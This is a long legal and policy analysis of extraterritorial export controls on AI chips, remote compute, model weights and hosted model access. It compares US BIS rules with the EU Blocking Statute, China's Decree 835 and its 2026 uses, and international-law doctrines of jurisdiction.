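# Telling legitimate from illegitimate extraterritorial export controls on AI models, compute and weights

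## What is being controlled, and when is a control extraterritorial?

An export control is a law that requires people to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or foreign people. Governments wrote such laws for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In recent years the United States has extended them to the chips that train and run AI models, to the data centres that rent out those chips, and in 2026 to the models themselves. Most of these rules come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

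Other states object to how far such rules reach. In April 2026 China's State Council issued Decree 835, which lets ministries declare that a foreign measure improperly exercises jurisdiction beyond the foreign state's borders, after which nobody may help enforce it. China Daily, a state newspaper, links the decree to Beijing's long-standing opposition to "unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction". The decree targets more than US measures. *State Council Decree 835* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, records that on 19 August 2026 China's Ministry of Justice used it against European Union investigations into foreign subsidies.

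The debate is about how to tell which restrictions on foreigners are abuses, since few people think all of them are. One proposed rule condemns ad hoc sanctions and accepts general compliance frameworks. Judging this rule first requires understanding what states are restricting and how.

### Four things a state can withhold

Chips are ordinary goods, shipped across a border in servers and then held by the buyer. The seller's government can stop a shipment by refusing permission. Once the servers are in another country, the government can only threaten penalties or block later shipments.

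Remote compute is computing power rented from chips in someone else's data centre. The customer sends in data and programs and gets back results, while the chips stay where they are. BIS (2009) advised a company that such a service fell outside the EAR, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality either. This advice became very important once Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best AI chips, because it appeared they could still rent time on them elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power into China. A data centre's operator can end such a service at any time, and the government of the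 country where the data centre is located can order it to. The US is now trying to regulate the same operators from outside that country, through a rule of November 2026.

Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, are enough to run it anywhere. When weights are exported, a copy of a file crosses the border and the original stays behind. The United States first listed weights for control in a January 2025 rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS later declined to enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. A developer has complete control of the weights until a copy gets out, and then nobody has control. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) points out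 that weights cannot be recalled and that a thief can strip out the model's built-in safeguards. Some developers give up control on purpose by publishing their weights. The EAR do not cover published material, and posting software or technology on the open internet counts as publication.

With hosted access, a model runs on its provider's servers, and the user sends prompts and receives outputs but never holds the weights. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS treated hosted software much as it had treated rented computing, because the foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. BIS added that technology might leave, which matters a great deal for AI because a model's answer can itself be controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports a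 test in which the Law Reform Institute questioned models from four leading US developers without trying to get around their safeguards. Each model produced information that US law would probably class as controlled technical data for at least one category of weapon or military equipment, though the testers did not build anything to check the answers. Either the developer or the cloud company that carries the model can cut off hosted access. When Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models in June 2026, it asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as the British broadcaster LBC reported.

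A company loses control of chips or weights once it ships them, but it can still cut off customers who buy computing time or model access. A government can therefore cut off foreign customers by regulating the companies in its territory that sell these services, without applying or enforcing its rules abroad.

### The vocabulary of export control

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines most of the terms exactly. If a Californian company sells a server full of AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia, sending it out of the United States is an *export*. If the Malaysian buyer sells it on to a firm in Jakarta, that is a *re-export*, a shipment from one foreign country to another. The EAR still apply because they cover US-origin items wherever those items are. If the server stays in its Malaysian rack but the owner stops using it for a local bank and starts training a model on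 it for a Chinese company, that can be an *in-country transfer*, a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.

A *deemed export* can occur without anything crossing a border. If a laboratory in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, US law treats the disclosure as an export to India. Disclosures to US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt (BIS, *Deemed Exports*).

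An item can be "subject to the EAR" and need no permission to be exported. A *licence* is the permission BIS gives when the item, destination, buyer or use requires it, and the chance of getting one depends heavily on how officials review applications. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so exporters still needed a licence but had some prospect of getting one.

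An *end-use control* requires a licence because of what the buyer will do, even where the item and the destination would not require one. Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, in *EAR Part 744*, a BIS training presentation, call this a "catch-all". A seller who may freely send a graphics card to a games studio needs a licence if the seller knows that a laboratory will use the card, and an AI model running on it, to design a chemical weapon. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape by declining to look. Some controls turn on who the buyer is. The licence requirement for advanced chips follows companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) sets out. ("D:5" is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, China among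 them.)

BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by sending an individual company an *is-informed letter* saying that it needs a licence for a specified export. Anthropic received one in June 2026 covering its Mythos and Fable models.

The *foreign direct product rule* reaches furthest from US soil. It brings foreign-made goods under the EAR because they were made with US technology or equipment. An AI chip made in Taiwan with US machinery can need a US licence to go to China, even if no part of it has ever been in the United States.

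### Conduct abroad and effects abroad

A measure is extraterritorial when it governs conduct outside the regulating state. The re-export rule is one example: the Malaysian dealer who sells to Jakarta acts entirely in South-East Asia but may still have to apply to BIS. The November 2026 rule on remote compute is also extraterritorial. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule imposes duties even on a foreign data-centre operator that had no part in importing the chips. People in that position are subject to both US and foreign law, and under the EAR, complying with either does not excuse them from the other.

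An order to a domestic company works differently. If the US government tells a US company to stop serving customers abroad, the company complies at home. The customers lose the service, but the order places no obligation on them.

An extraterritorial rule can disrupt foreign users less than an order sent to a domestic company. The remote compute rule requires a licence only where a data centre gives companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of combined chip power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already above that line got 90 days to obtain one. A hospital in Portugal that rents computing time to read its own scans would be unaffected. The June letter went to a single company in the United States, but it covered every foreign national.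 According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company therefore disabled both models for all its customers, which would have cut off the Portuguese hospital immediately if it used either one.

That comparison covers how many people were affected and how quickly, but not how much money they lost. Anthropic's other models kept running, and a Chinese developer that loses a rented cluster may well lose more than any one customer did in June. Still, the comparison is enough to show that a measure's reach doesn't determine how much harm it does abroad. Whether a measure is extraterritorial depends on whose conduct it governs, and we have to assess the harm separately.

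### Legitimate in what sense?

People who call a control "illegitimate" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that domestic law does not authorise it. A national court can decide whether the legislature gave the agency this power and whether the agency used it properly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises this doubt about the June letter. BIS had held for years that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. WilmerHale see the same weakness in parts of the compute rule.

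They may mean that international law does not permit it. That depends on whether the regulating state has enough connection with the conduct, through territory, nationality, effects or the origin of an item. Neither a clear domestic statute nor a foreign government's objection settles this. For example, when China's Ministry of Justice called the EU's measures unlawful, it was applying a Chinese regulation, so its announcement does not establish whether the measures violate international law.

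Or they may mean that the control is not justified on its merits, because it prevents too little harm to warrant the burdens it imposes, including those on foreigners who have no vote in the matter. Just Security gives the example that if heavy restrictions hobble US models while Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot work without comparable ones, the United States loses business and may gain no security. Such a control could be a bad idea even if it rested on a sound statute and an undisputed connection. Conversely, an agency may respond sensibly to a real danger but lack the legal power to do so.

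### The sanctions-framework distinction

Under the proposed rule, ad hoc unilateral sanctions are illegitimate, and general compliance frameworks with a stated public-interest aim are legitimate. An ad hoc sanction is a restriction aimed at a named company, product or country by individual decision. A general framework is a published rule that applies to everyone who meets stated conditions.

The rule is appealing because a government that singles out one target may be retaliating, and it has less room to do that if it must publish its conditions in advance and apply them to its friends as well. But the rule does not specify which of the three senses of "legitimate" it is about, and an ad hoc order can be fully authorized under domestic law. The word "unilateral" does not help separate the controls either, because even the most general provisions of the EAR are one state's law.

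The remaining distinction combines two contrasts, one of form and one of aim. In form, a measure is either ad hoc or general. In aim, it is either punitive, meant to punish its target or change the target's behavior, or in the public interest, meant to prevent a harm such as a cyberattack or the development of a weapon. A measure of either form can have either aim, so there are four combinations.

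| Form | Aim | Example | Verdict under the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Punitive | A minister bars one foreign AI company from renting chips, in retaliation for its government's tariffs (invented) | Illegitimate |
| Ad hoc | Public-interest | BIS sends one developer an is-informed letter, citing national security | None |
| General | Punitive | A published law cuts off AI services to every country that taxes the regulating state's technology companies (invented) | None |
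| General | Public-interest | The EAR require a licence for any item that the seller knows will help make chemical weapons, anywhere in the world | Legitimate |

The distinction gives a verdict only where form and aim agree. For the other two rows, it doesn't settle which contrast matters more. This is more than a small defect, because mixed cases are not rare. For example, BIS keeps an Entity List of named foreign parties subject to special licence requirements, which looks plainly ad hoc. Yet according to Tongele and colleagues, listing a company requires "specific and articulable facts" showing involvement in, or a significant risk of, activities against US national security or foreign policy. National security is a public-interest aim on most accounts, but foreign policy may not be.

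The formal distinction between general frameworks and ad hoc measures is also blurred. Since 2022 the EAR have included a foreign direct product rule for Russia and Belarus. The rule is a general framework, because BIS published it and any seller in the world whose goods meet its conditions must comply. But it also names the countries it targets, which is characteristic of an ad hoc measure. US controls on AI chips combine the two forms in much the same way when they depend on whether a buyer is headquartered in China.

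## Do blocking laws really separate sanctions from general compliance rules?

A blocking law forbids people under a state's jurisdiction to comply with specified foreign measures. Drafting one requires specifying which foreign measures are improper, so if states distinguish ad hoc sanctions from general frameworks, the distinction should appear in these laws. The European Union has had a blocking law since 1996. China has had one since 2021 and a much stronger one since April 2026. None of the three makes this distinction, and China has so far used the 2026 law only against investigations under a general framework.

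### The EU Blocking Statute

In 1996 the US Congress passed two laws that penalised foreigners for business they did outside the United States. The Helms-Burton Act let US nationals sue anyone who profited from property that Cuba had confiscated from them. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act exposed any company in the world to sanctions if it invested $40 million or more in a year in either country's oil industry. The EU responded that November with Regulation 2271/96, usually called the Blocking Statute.

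In the recitals of the EU's blocking statute, which give the reasons for the law, legislators objected that a third country was trying to regulate people under the member states' jurisdiction. They said the extraterritorial application of that country's laws violated international law and impeded free trade. The annex originally listed the two US statutes of 1996, an earlier statute on Cuba and the US Treasury's regulations on Cuban assets. EU companies may not comply with any of the listed laws, and EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments that give effect to them. Anyone who loses money because of these laws can sue to recover it. A company that would suffer serious damage by refusing to comply can ask the European Commission for an exemption.

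In 2018, after President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, the Commission added the US statutes and regulations behind the reimposed sanctions to the annex. The change took effect on 7 August, the day the first of those sanctions returned.

Every law on the EU's blocking list in 1996 and 2018 was a sanctions law. The EU left out US antitrust law, US securities law and the EAR, although all of them reach abroad. This is the best evidence in European practice for something like a distinction between sanctions and general compliance frameworks. But the Iran and Libya Act was a published statute that applied to every investor above the threshold, and its stated aim was to deny the two governments money for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. On its face, that makes it a general framework with a public-interest aim, which would be legitimate under the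 distinction. A defender could answer that the Act was still a sanction because it singled out two countries. But if targeting a country makes a law an illegitimate sanction, US chip controls on China are illegitimate too. The legislators themselves objected to the Act because they thought the United States had no right to regulate what a French oil company did in Iran.

In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what the statute means for companies. Telekom Deutschland belongs to a group that earned about half its revenue in the United States. In November 2018, days after the United States put Bank Melli back on its sanctions list, Telekom cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's German branch without an order from any US official.

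The Court held that the ban on compliance applies even without such an order. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court may annul the cancellation, unless doing so would harm the company disproportionately. In weighing that harm, the court should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption. The judges did not have to decide whether the US laws belonged in the annex, so the ruling addresses how strictly the prohibition applies but gives no test for telling proper foreign laws from improper ones.

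### China's 2021 rules

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the country's first blocking rules, *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法*, in January 2021. Under Article 2, they apply only when a foreign law or measure improperly stops Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. The rules apply if the United States punishes a Chinese refinery for buying oil from Iran, but not if it forbids a Californian company to sell chips to a buyer in Shanghai, because that sale involves no third country.

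A Chinese company that runs into such a restriction must report it to MOFCOM within 30 days. A group of agencies led by the ministry then considers whether the restriction breaks international law, how it affects China's sovereignty, security and development interests and the rights of Chinese citizens and companies, and any other relevant factors. The agencies need not consider whether the restriction is general or ad hoc. The phrase "laws and measures" in the title covers both statutes and individual decisions.

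The EU's annex at least lists the laws a company must not obey. China's rules contain no list, only factors, so companies have to wait for an order, and none came for more than five years.

### Decree 835, article by article

Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 835 on 7 April 2026, and the government published it on 13 April. As a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, it ranks above MOFCOM's rules. Unlike those rules, it is not limited to third-country business. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), by two lawyers at Global Law Office, reads the decree as covering every kind of "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for US laws that reach abroad.

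English versions of the decree can mislead on two terms. The Chinese title describes the foreign jurisdiction it counters as *budang* (不当), which means improper. The government's own English report, Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), uses "unlawful", and several law firms use "unjustified". These are different accusations, since a measure can be improper without breaking any law. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* calls the decree's blacklist the "Unreliable Entity List", which is the name of a separate MOFCOM instrument from 2020. The blacklist's Chinese name is 恶意实体清单, the Malicious Entity List, as Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2026) confirm in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, a memorandum for foreign banks.

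**Article 4** gives the Chinese government a right to exercise extraterritorial jurisdiction over conduct that has an "appropriate connection" with China, under Chinese law, treaties or the principle of reciprocity. If another state also claims jurisdiction over that conduct, the two may settle the matter by treaty, diplomacy or talks between agencies. Geopolitechs describes a shift from defensive blocking to an affirmative claim of jurisdiction. The lawyers in CTILS play this down and correctly note that the power to counter foreign measures comes from other articles. But a government that claims this right for itself needs a more specific objection to a foreign law than that it is extraterritorial.

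**Article 6** shows what that is. The Ministry of Justice (MOJ), working with other agencies, must weigh four factors:

1. whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations;
2. whether the regulated conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state;
3. whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations;
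4. any other factor that ought to count.

The connection factor is new since 2021. Xinhua's bilingual text of the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) uses the same Chinese word for "appropriate" (适当) in Articles 4 and 6, so on paper China holds other states to the standard it sets for itself. The drafters did not make a measure's form a factor and did not mention its aim. An official could consider either under "other factors", but is not required to.

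*From Legality to Justification*, by Tang, a professor of international law at Wuhan University, offers the fullest account of how the factors might work. Tang expects the connection factor to become central. Conduct or substantial effects on the regulating state's territory, or a real link of nationality, would normally be enough. A minor foreign component or an indirect supply-chain link would need further justification. Applied to AI, this test would make the foreign direct product rule harder to justify than an ad hoc order to a domestic company, even though the rule is general in form, because a product's only link to the United States may be the machinery in the factory that made it.

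Tang also argues that the decree creates a class of foreign measures that are legal but still unacceptable. The decree's text only partly supports this. Article 6 treats illegality as one of several considerations, but Article 3, which gives China the right to respond, refers to foreign states that act "in violation of international law". On a strict reading, China may counter a measure only if it is illegal, and the other factors help officials decide whether it is. The MOJ has published no guidance that settles the point. Tang concedes that without guidance the fourth factor could give officials unlimited discretion, and that if every state wrote its own interests into such a test, calling a measure "justified" might mean little more than that a state was strong enough to insist on it.

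The consequences of a finding depend on which instrument a ministry uses, and commentators have confused these instruments. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* calls a May 2026 notice from China's Ministry of Justice a "prohibition order", but CMS found in August that the ministry had not yet issued one.

| Instrument | Issued by | Effect | Risk for those who disobey | Use |
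|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking order (2021 rules) | MOFCOM | Nobody under Chinese jurisdiction may recognise, implement or comply with a specified foreign measure | Warning, order to correct, fine | First used in May 2026, on US sanctions |
| Announcement (Decree 835, Article 6) | MOJ | Nobody may implement or help implement a specified foreign measure | Lawsuits by Chinese parties who suffer harm (Article 14) | May and August 2026, on EU investigations |
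| Prohibition order (Decree 835, Article 13) | MOJ | Particular people or companies must stop implementing a measure | Fines and limits on trade, public contracts, data transfers and travel (Article 17) | None by August 2026 |

According to CTILS, a company that ignores an announcement risks a lawsuit but faces no administrative penalty unless it also defies a prohibition order. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply to the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with the foreign measure within a stated scope. CMS knows of no public case showing how the ministry would handle such a request.

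Article 8 lets ministries put foreign organisations and individuals on the Malicious Entity List for promoting or taking part in an improper measure. The ministries can then bar those listed from China, freeze their assets there, cut them off from Chinese trade and data, and do the same to organisations they control. CTILS expects the list to include politicians, think tanks and scholars but not ordinary companies, though the article sets no such limit. The objection that the US Entity List is ad hoc applies equally to this list.

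Article 19 comes closest to mentioning general compliance frameworks. Under it, officials countering improper jurisdiction should follow any special rules in other Chinese laws on anti-corruption, antitrust, unfair competition, export control, data security and judicial assistance. This presupposes that a foreign antitrust or export-control measure can be improper, so the article is not a list of foreign laws that China accepts. A further paragraph covers foreign restrictions on business between China and third countries, where any special Chinese rules again take precedence. CTILS takes this to mean that MOFCOM's 2021 rules come first in such cases.

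### Where the distinction comes from

No legal text in either system states the sanctions-framework distinction, but its two halves appear separately in Chinese officials' statements. Asia News Network's *Beijing bans US sanctions on five Chinese companies, signals legal recourse* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson said China opposes unilateral sanctions that lack United Nations authorisation and a basis in international law. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reports that on 1 December a ministry spokesperson responded to US criticism of China's own new laws by describing them as defensive, in line with international practice and aimed at no particular country.

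The ministry made these statements seven months apart, about different things, and they don't fit together well. Combined, they give roughly the rule under test, which treats unilateral sanctions as illegitimate and general protective laws as legitimate. But the reason given in May, the lack of UN authorisation, would also count against general frameworks such as the EAR, which don't have it either.

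When the MOJ published the decree, it also argued that Chinese countermeasures differ in essence from Western long-arm jurisdiction because they respond to another state's wrong. CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) translates this official explanation into Japanese, along with all 20 articles. The MOJ's distinction depends on who acted first, so a Chinese countermeasure could count as defensive however ad hoc or punitive it was.

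Chinese scholars who wrote before the decree did not rely on the distinction in their main arguments either. Liao Shiping's *国内法域外适用及其应对* begins by observing that states quite often apply their domestic law abroad, and treats growing US unilateralism as the reason for concern. Liao's long-term remedy is for China to develop extraterritorial laws of its own. Li Qingming's *论美国域外管辖* treats "long-arm jurisdiction" as one part of extraterritorial jurisdiction. Li objects to how far US claims reach, and urges China to oppose *excessive* ones and pass a blocking law. State media went further after the decree was issued. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益* praises Decree 835 for covering every field in which a foreign state improperly applies its law to Chinese people, including data security and judicial assistance. A government that accepted general compliance frameworks would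 be unlikely to want such broad scope.

The EU's legislators objected to the "extra-territorial application" of the US laws and did not mention the laws' form. The sanctions-framework distinction is therefore best understood as an outsider's tidied-up version of official rhetoric. It may still be right, because a rule can describe what states do even if they never write it down. The 2026 cases can test whether this one does.

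### The order on five refineries

MOFCOM issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, after the United States sanctioned five Chinese refineries for their alleged part in the Iranian oil trade. The United States had put them on its Specially Designated Nationals List, which freezes a company's US assets and bans dealings with it. Xinhua's *China blocks U.S. sanctions on five Chinese firms* (2026) identifies them as Hengli Petrochemical's Dalian refinery and four others in Shandong and Hebei. MOFCOM forbade anyone to recognise, enforce or comply with these sanctions. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order also binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

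This was a change of policy. Beijing had long denounced such sanctions while quietly letting companies obey them to protect its access to the US financial system, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Rare Defiance of US Sanctions Sparks Showdown Over Banks* (2026). But companies can apply for an exemption if obeying the ministry's order would cause them exceptional hardship, Fortune (2026) reports.

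The case fits the distinction between sanctions and general compliance rules better than any other. US officials had listed five companies by name to pursue a foreign-policy goal, and China called the result improper. The difficulty is that the listings applied published rules. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *从制度到实践*, identify their legal basis as Executive Orders 13902 and 13846, which underlie US sanctions on Iranian energy and oil. MOFCOM blocked the measures US officials had taken against the five companies under those orders, not the orders as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* interprets this narrow scope as a deliberate choice to concentrate on high-stakes disputes.

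Xie and colleagues attribute the objection to the sanctions' reach. Primary sanctions mostly bind people and transactions with a US link, while secondary sanctions can penalise foreigners for dealings that have none. An objection to the lack of a US link would apply equally to a general statute with the same reach.

The 2021 factors did little to constrain the outcome. A legal commentary, CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*, cites the US strikes on Iran and the turmoil in the Persian Gulf as reasons for concern about the security of China's oil supply. It calls the harm to Chinese companies self-evident and leaves the remaining factors to the government's discretion. Under that approach, almost any sanction on a large Chinese company would qualify for a blocking order.

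### Two notices against a general framework

Thirteen days later the MOJ used Decree 835 for the first time, against the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR), which is not a sanction. The FSR lets the European Commission investigate whether money from governments outside the EU distorts competition inside it. It applies to companies of any nationality and its stated aim is fair competition, which makes it a very clear example of a general framework with a public-interest aim.

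While investigating Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned maker of security scanners, the European Commission asked the company's European subsidiaries for their employees' emails, which were stored on the parent company's servers in China. According to Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, the Chinese ministries complained that the demand was so broad that it plainly violated international law, and that the EU had also pressed Chinese banks for large amounts of unrelated information. On 15 May, China's Ministry of Justice issued Announcement 5, which declared the cross-border investigation improper and barred anyone from helping to carry it out.

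Announcement 8, worded much the same, followed on 19 August. This time the Commission was examining the Chinese online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy.

Defenders of the distinction can reasonably reply that China accepts the general framework and rejects particular abuses of it. The MOJ did not call the FSR improper. Yang (2026), in *China hits back in EU subsidy probe dispute*, reports that the ministry complained about "certain" investigative practices, and Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues (2026), in *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"*, quote its objection to demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information located in China. On CMS's similar reading of Announcement 8, the MOJ did not dispute the EU's authority to review the JD.com deal or try to stop the review.

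This is a correct reading of the two notices, but Chinese statements have not always been so careful. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes the whole Nuctech investigation as unlawful. MOFCOM had already complained about a pattern of enforcement in January 2025, when, as Laprévote and colleagues note, it found that the Commission's FSR practices towards Chinese companies were a barrier to trade and investment.

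But if we accept this reply, a legitimate framework can produce an improper demand, so we can't tell whether a measure is proper just from its belonging to a general framework. Nor can we rescue the distinction by calling the demand itself ad hoc because the Commission addressed it to one company by individual decision. Officials enforce every general law through individual decisions, such as a tax audit of one taxpayer, so that standard would make every general law ad hoc once it was enforced.

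The two notices look similar to the refinery order. In May MOFCOM blocked individual listings under published US executive orders, and in May and August the MOJ blocked individual demands under a published EU regulation. The Americans wanted to cut off Iran's oil revenue and the Europeans wanted evidence about subsidies, but China condemned both for reaching too far into business or information that it regards as its own.

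The Commission can contest that complaint. It addressed its request to companies registered in the EU, and Mei explains that, from a European point of view, the server's location reflects how Nuctech organises its business. The subsidiaries face legal risks whichever side is right. Mei finds no defence in EU law for a company that disobeys because a foreign government told it to, so the Commission may fine the subsidiaries or draw adverse conclusions from their silence. If they hand over the emails, they risk a lawsuit in China, although Mei thinks enforcement there would be largely symbolic against a company with no Chinese assets. An exemption under Article 6 might help, but these are for Chinese citizens and organisations, and it isn't clear that a company registered in an EU member state qualifies.

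Blocking laws have targeted general regulation as well as sanctions. Debevoise reads the Nuctech notice as a sign of China's displeasure with EU regulation it considers too invasive, and not just as retaliation. An earlier European example is Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, passed largely in response to litigation under US antitrust law, which is a general framework. The Act forbids British courts to enforce foreign judgments for multiple damages.

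### No determination yet on AI or chips

China has not applied Decree 835 to any control on AI models, computing power or chips. By late August, CMS had counted only the two EU cases. On 30 November the US government warned American companies about the decree and five others. The text of the warning in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026) also cites only the uses in May and August.

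On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule imposes duties on data-centre operators and requires licences for shipments of these chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there might end up serving China. The next day a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule is published and has a stated security aim, though it does name countries. If Beijing separated sanctions from general compliance rules, one would expect Guo to acknowledge that such a rule is easier to justify than a sanction on a single company. He did not, and he accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

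MOFCOM's statement of the same day may show which instrument it has in mind. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), its spokesperson accuses the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese enterprises "and those of other countries", and threatens countermeasures if the interference persists. That wording is close to Article 2 of the 2021 rules. It also fits the case of a Malaysian data centre that turns away a Chinese developer because of the US rule, since the restriction then falls on business between China and a third country. If the lawyers in CTILS are right about Article 19, the matter falls first to MOFCOM under its older rules, and we can infer little from the absence of an MOJ announcement about how China judges the chip controls.

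A blocking order would do little for the developer. It would bind the Malaysian operator's Chinese subsidiary, if there is one, but not the operator in Malaysia. To pressure the operator itself, Chinese ministries would have to use the Malicious Entity List. The operator would then have to weigh its business in China against its supply of US chips, and most of what it sells depends on those chips.

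## How much connection does international law require?

Under Decree 835, Chinese officials must weigh whether a foreign state has an "appropriate connection" with the conduct it regulates. International law imposes a similar requirement on every state. No treaty defines this requirement, so lawyers infer it from custom (what states regularly do because they think the law requires or allows it) and from a few judgments, the most famous of which concerns a collision at sea.

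### The *Lotus* judgment

In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas near Istanbul, and people on the Turkish ship died. Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if a rule of international law allowed it, and Turkey replied that it was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

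The judges ruled for Turkey in 1927. They held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, so Turkish police could not lawfully have gone to Marseille to arrest Demons. But they also held that a state acting within its own territory has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws to events abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions.

Many lawyers conclude that international law permits whatever it does not forbid. Wani (2026), in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, notes that the *Lotus* judgment is famous for this "residual" principle, under which a state can rely on its own sovereignty where no rule either forbids or permits an act. Under this principle, China could not object to the US rule on remote compute without identifying a rule that prohibits it. But the judges also gave a much narrower reason for allowing Turkey to prosecute. The victims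 died on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory, so Turkey was punishing an act that took effect at home. A court could reach the same result today without granting states a general freedom to regulate conduct abroad.

Few now defend that general freedom. According to Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), state practice has moved away from *Lotus*, and a state now needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. *La extensión territorial del Derecho de la Unión Europea* (López-Jacoiste Diaz, 2026) recounts a similar finding by the UN's International Law Commission in 2006, that every accepted ground for regulating conduct abroad rests on a sufficient connection with the people, property or acts concerned.

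Hemler (2025), in *Deconstructing blocking statutes*, agrees that states usually need a connection to what they regulate, but argues that a law without one doesn't violate another state's sovereignty, because the regulating state issues and enforces it only at home. Hemler thinks the requirement helps protect people from conflicting duties to several states. If Hemler is right, blocking laws can't be defended as protecting sovereignty, but a Malaysian data-centre operator facing conflicting US and Chinese rules has the problem that the requirement is meant to prevent.

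### The recognised connections

The most convenient statement of the law comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors that publishes legal summaries called Restatements. They are not binding, and a foreign government may suspect them of an American slant, though the latest one cites the practice of more than 50 other countries. Dodge, who helped draft it, quotes its basic rule in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* (2018). That rule, section 407, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and "the subject of the regulation". Four kinds of connection matter for AI.

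**Territory** covers "persons, property, and conduct" inside the state, in wording reproduced on the online casebook H2O's page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States*. This is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction, but a territorial link can be very weak. Ryngaert (2021) asks in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* whether a foreign payment has a genuine connection with the United States merely because banks cleared it through a US account. A similar doubt would arise if the United States claimed authority over a Malaysian data centre because its customers logged in through a server in Virginia.

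**Nationality** lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, but it can be hard to decide which companies are its own. *Leading the Way or Crossing the Line?* (Feld, 2026) finds that customary international law recognises claims by the state where a company is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. A claim based only on who owns the company remains controversial. Nationality therefore covers a US cloud company's own operations in Dublin, but gives much weaker support to an order to a separate Irish company it owns.

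Under the **effects** principle, a state can regulate conduct abroad that has, in the Restatement's words, "a substantial effect within its territory". The principle is usually applied in competition law, for example when foreign manufacturers fix the prices of goods sold in Germany and German buyers pay more. López-Jacoiste Diaz reports that the EU's Court of Justice accepted this basis in a case about the chipmaker Intel, for conduct with a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect in the Union. This test excludes much of the harm that governments fear from AI chips, because most of that harm is several steps and decisions removed from the sale.

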